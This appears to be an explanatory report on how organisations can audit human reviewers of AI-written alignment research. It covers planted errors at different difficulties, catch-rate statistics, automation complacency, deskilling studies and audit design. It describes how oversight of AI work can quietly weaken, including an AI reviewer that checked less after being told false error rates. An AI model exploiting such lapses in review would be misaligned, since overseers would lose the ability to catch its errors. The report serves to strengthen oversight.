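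If ten papers share a false assumption, a reviewer who finds it in one knows where to look in the rest. But if she overlooks it in the first paper, she will probably overlook it in the other nine. An audit that plants a separate error in each paper wouldn't reveal this. Judging by its results, a reviewer with a 95% catch rate would be almost certain to notice something wrong in ten flawed papers.

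### How much of the research can people check?

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that relies on experiments. He thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology, where experiments and mathematics have helped experts settle many disagreements. Companies that want AI to cure diseases will also have to learn how to check its research, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether a safety plan makes sense, because people can only think and argue about it, and they often never agree. He hopes automated experiments will improve the methods people use to check other research.

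Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge research by the text alone. They usually have reason to believe a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less evidence of this for an AI. So a reviewer may need to check an AI's paper more carefully, even if it looks exactly like a colleague's.

The disagreement is partly about how much judgement an experiment requires. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine testing requires choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. Engineers who test physical machines can measure whether they covered the relevant situations, and such methods could turn some of these choices into routine checks. The checks still wouldn't show whether the test measured the right thing. Kirgis and colleagues found serious errors of judgement in experimental research, so work can be open to testing and still contain them. But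 experts could identify those errors, as Carlsmith would expect.

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will trust AI research less. If reviewers keep finding careless work, they might give a thousand AI papers the weight of a few human ones. AI would then speed up research less than people hoped, but it wouldn't make them overconfident. This seems right as long as reviewers can see the careless work. In the worked example, though, the number of errors they find in a batch falls from 82 to 8, so they would probably start to trust the research more. To discount it correctly, they would need to know their catch rate on the errors that remain.

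Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study this with natural errors. Researchers could give non-specialists work that specialists can judge reliably, then count how many errors the non-specialists catch. They could also use research projects that are finished, so the right answers are known, but too recent for the AI to have seen. Either method could measure how well reviewers catch hard errors that an AI really made, though not errors that the specialists also miss.

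## Would a falling catch rate on easy errors give warning in time?

A yearly audit can warn an organisation that its reviewers are losing the ability to check research only if the audit score drops noticeably before the number of serious errors getting through rises much. Whether it does depends on whether the reviewers are getting worse or are as good as ever while the errors become harder to find.

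### When reviewers lose skill

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of easy errors and 49% of hard ones, a gap of 3 in log-odds. If their skill falls by 1 on the same scale, they will catch 87% of the easy errors and 26% of the hard ones. An auditor who plants 100 errors of each kind before and after the change will, on average, see the easy rate fall by about 1.9 standard errors and the hard rate by about 3.4. If she treats a fall of at least two standard errors as a warning, she will get one from the easy errors a little under half the time and from the hard errors more than 90% of the time.

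A smaller audit gives warning later. With 50 easy errors a year, the expected fall in the catch rate doesn't reach two standard errors until reviewers catch only 82% of easy errors and 19% of hard ones. With 50 hard errors a year instead, the expected fall reaches two standard errors while reviewers still catch about 30% of hard errors.

The number of errors the auditor needs in each round, for an 80% chance of detecting the same loss of skill, depends on their difficulty:

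| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Errors needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 220 |
| 81% | 61% | 77 |
| 49% | 26% | 67 |
| 11% | 4% | 240 |

Errors that almost everyone misses are therefore as poor a warning as errors that almost everyone catches.

### When reviewers stop looking

Easy errors give the better warning if reviewers keep their skill but read less. If they skip 15% of each report, their catch rate falls from 95% to 81% on easy errors and from 49% to 41% on hard ones. With 100 errors of each kind, the easy rate falls by 3.2 standard errors and the hard rate by only 1.0. The easy rate falls further because reviewers would have caught nearly every easy error on the skipped pages, but only about half of the hard ones.

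Reviewers might keep reading every page but stop doing slow checks, such as rerunning an analysis. They would still notice easy errors like swapped labels, so only the catch rate on hard errors would fall.

### Do people check AI's work less carefully?

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop monitoring a machine closely once it seems reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as an AI's errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

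An AI reviewer can become complacent too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI check the figures in briefs that another had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. Its skill hadn't changed, so even easy planted errors would have exposed the problem.

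People seem more likely to keep checking but choose checks that can't reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed it out. In two others, the code had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

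In 65 of those 71 cases, they checked more than the experiment required. But they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. An audit that planted only visible failures would have given these people an excellent score.

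The reviewers also overestimated how well they had checked. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are therefore can't replace an audit.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. This could easily be chance, because those 11 cases came from only six people and, overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, reviewers are most careful just after an incident, when a manager is most likely to order an audit.

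People can let even an obvious error stand because they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from it if they thought an AI had given the original mark than if they thought a colleague had. When the fair mark was 2, the supposed source made no clear difference. An auditor who plants errors only in work by human authors could therefore overestimate how well reviewers check an AI's work.

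### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

These experiments measure how well people check at one time, not whether they get worse. The best-known evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, sometimes with AI software that highlights suspicious areas. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without the software, just before and just after their clinics began using it for other patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

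A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. However, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

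Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, so the decline may disappear once doctors stop using it. How hard the growths are to find may matter too. The Norwegian measure left out growths under 5 millimetres, which are probably easier to miss. If doctors lose the ability to find small growths first, this measure wouldn't show it.

The trial also shows how hard it is to detect decline in one person. One experienced doctor found growths in 36% of 216 colonoscopies before using the software and in 28% of 260 afterwards. The fall is only 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. A similar decline in a research reviewer would usually be harder to detect, because few reviewers will ever receive 200 planted errors.

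*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over a month, using an AI for part of each session. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. They got worse at spotting fake items but no worse at recognising real ones, so the decline wasn't just a change in how suspicious they were overall. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Fatigue or short-term dependence may explain much of the difference between the two declines. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) adds that the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't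 show that AI caused the decline.

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause, but most cover short periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse once they worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But a third found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores and that most of the gain lasted a week, so the effect seems to depend a great deal on how people use AI.

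The engineers had failed to acquire a skill more than they had lost one, and a falling catch rate can't reveal that. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that lost skill is the most visible kind of harm to learning because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. A reviewer who has always relied on AI has no better past score for comparison. An organisation should therefore compare new reviewers with a fixed standard as well as with their own earlier results.

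None of these studies followed catch rates on easy and hard errors separately over time. The prediction that lost skill shows up first on hard errors comes from the Rasch model, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who review AI research.

### When the errors get harder

A fixed set of planted errors, whether easy or hard, gives no warning if training makes the natural errors harder to find while the reviewers stay the same.

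The same thing can happen when an AI becomes better than its reviewers at the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares scores on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly, while the strongest model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. Suppose an expert disputes the 2026 model's answer whenever hers differs, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, she would know the right answer to about four of the six the model got wrong, but she would wrongly dispute about 33 of the 94 it got right. Most of her objections would now be mistaken, even though she knows as much as she did in 2023.

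### Designing a better audit

An auditor can fix some of these problems by planting errors at several levels of difficulty, such as errors that 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of reviewers catch. She has to measure the difficulty, because guesses can be far off. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and their pilot study hadn't revealed this. If an auditor plants ten new "hard" errors each year, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, her average result will typically change by about nine points from one year to the next even if the reviewers don't change.

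To avoid this, she could write a large pool of errors at the start, test them all on a panel of people like her reviewers, and draw a fresh selection from each difficulty level every year. Reviewers would never see the same error twice, and the rounds would stay comparable. She shouldn't recalibrate the pool on current staff every year. If they were losing skill, she would keep replacing errors that had become too hard for them with easier ones, and their score could stay at 50% while they got worse.

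The auditor also needs sound items to measure false alarms. The experiment in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* is a good model. GPT-4 drafted a sound and a misleading version of each piece of advice to trainee teachers, and the researcher revised them. Experts rated the misleading versions for plausibility, and the researcher rewrote any that were too obvious or differed noticeably from the sound version in length or tone. The auditor could plant harmless edits in the same way, so that reviewers can't score well just by spotting edited text.

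The auditor should insert the errors into ordinary AI-written reports without warning the reviewers, and remove them before anyone relies on the reports. If reviewers normally use AI to check reports, this test will measure the person and the AI together. A separate test without AI would show what the person can still do without it, and Trattner recommends giving that test after a delay and with new material. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests taking a baseline soon after an AI system is introduced, while reviewers are still vigilant.

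Telling reviewers their results may improve their checking, but the audit then no longer measures how they would check without feedback. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that feedback can change how people handle the rest of their work. Their participants looked for cancerous cells in images, 20% of which contained one. People missed fewer of them when half of the images they got feedback on were cancerous than when only 20% were. An auditor could give feedback to half the reviewers at first and compare the two groups.

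Only natural errors can show whether the research itself is getting harder to check. The organisation could pick a random sample of reports that passed review and have specialists spend weeks on each, rerunning the experiments where possible. If the specialists keep finding errors while the catch rate on planted errors stays high, the planted errors no longer represent the natural ones.

### How much does a clean result prove?

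If reviewers catch all k planted errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on their true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. With 60 errors, the limit is about 5%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 errors with no misses, which would take six years at 50 errors a year. Lijo uses the same formula to work out how many clean drafts somebody must check before trusting an AI without review.

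The same formula applies to the specialists' sample. If they find no serious error in 60 reports that passed review, up to 5% of such reports could still contain one that specialists would have found.

### What to conclude from each combination of scores

If reviewers flag a large share of the sound items, their catch rates mean little. Otherwise, the two scores together suggest what is wrong:

| Easy errors | Hard errors | Likely explanation | What to do |
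|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Reviewers can find errors like the planted ones | Rely on review for similar work, and keep sampling natural errors |
| Good | Poor | Reviewers read the work but lack the skill or time to judge it | Bring in specialists, allow more time, or approve less work |
| Poor | Good | Reviewers ignore trivial errors or leave them to software | Find out whether those errors matter before retraining anyone |
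| Poor | Poor | Reviewers aren't reading closely or don't understand the work | Stop relying on their approval and show them the errors they missed to find out which |

An audit with only easy errors can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth.

### The cost of false warnings

An organisation that audits ten teams every quarter makes 40 comparisons a year. If it raises the alarm whenever a score falls by two standard errors, it has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm a year even if no team gets worse.

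Alarms are more trustworthy when they are based on hard errors. Suppose that in five of every 100 comparisons, a team's skill has really fallen by 1. With 67 hard errors per round, the auditor will typically detect four of the five declines and raise two or three false alarms. With 67 easy errors, she will detect fewer than two of the declines and raise just as many false alarms, so most of her warnings will be wrong and managers would have good reason to ignore them.

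How far an organisation should act on an uncertain alarm depends on how much it would lose by acting and by not acting. If pausing a team's approvals means losing a week of work, and an unnoticed decline would mean losing ten, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the decline is real exceeds 10%. The organisation could also respond in stages, for example by adding a second reviewer immediately and running another audit before it pauses anything.

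A real fall in the catch rate can also be harmless if the AI's work is improving. In Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The total time lost is lowest if she catches about 92% of errors when 10% of drafts contain one, but only 58% when 2% do. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. A manager should therefore estimate how many errors get through as well as what share reviewers catch. But better AI work is a much weaker reason to check less if one missed error could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

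### Errors that nobody can recognise yet

An auditor can plant errors that no reviewer will find. If she breaks one line of an analysis script, she knows the result is wrong even if everyone else misses it. An AI could help her write subtler changes, and she could confirm many of them by running the code. Anyone she showed one of these changes to would agree it was an error.

An auditor can't plant an error that people wouldn't recognise even after she pointed it out. An auditor in 1840 couldn't have tested whether medical reviewers noticed that a surgeon hadn't washed his hands, because hardly anyone knew it was a mistake. Alignment research may contain similar errors, such as a test that everyone accepts as evidence of safety but that measures something else. Specialists who recheck a sample of work for natural errors will miss these too.

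When researchers discover a new type of error, the auditor can add it to her pool and search old reports to count how many reviewers missed it. The search would show how long reviewers had been missing the error, but the organisation would already have acted on the reports that contained it.
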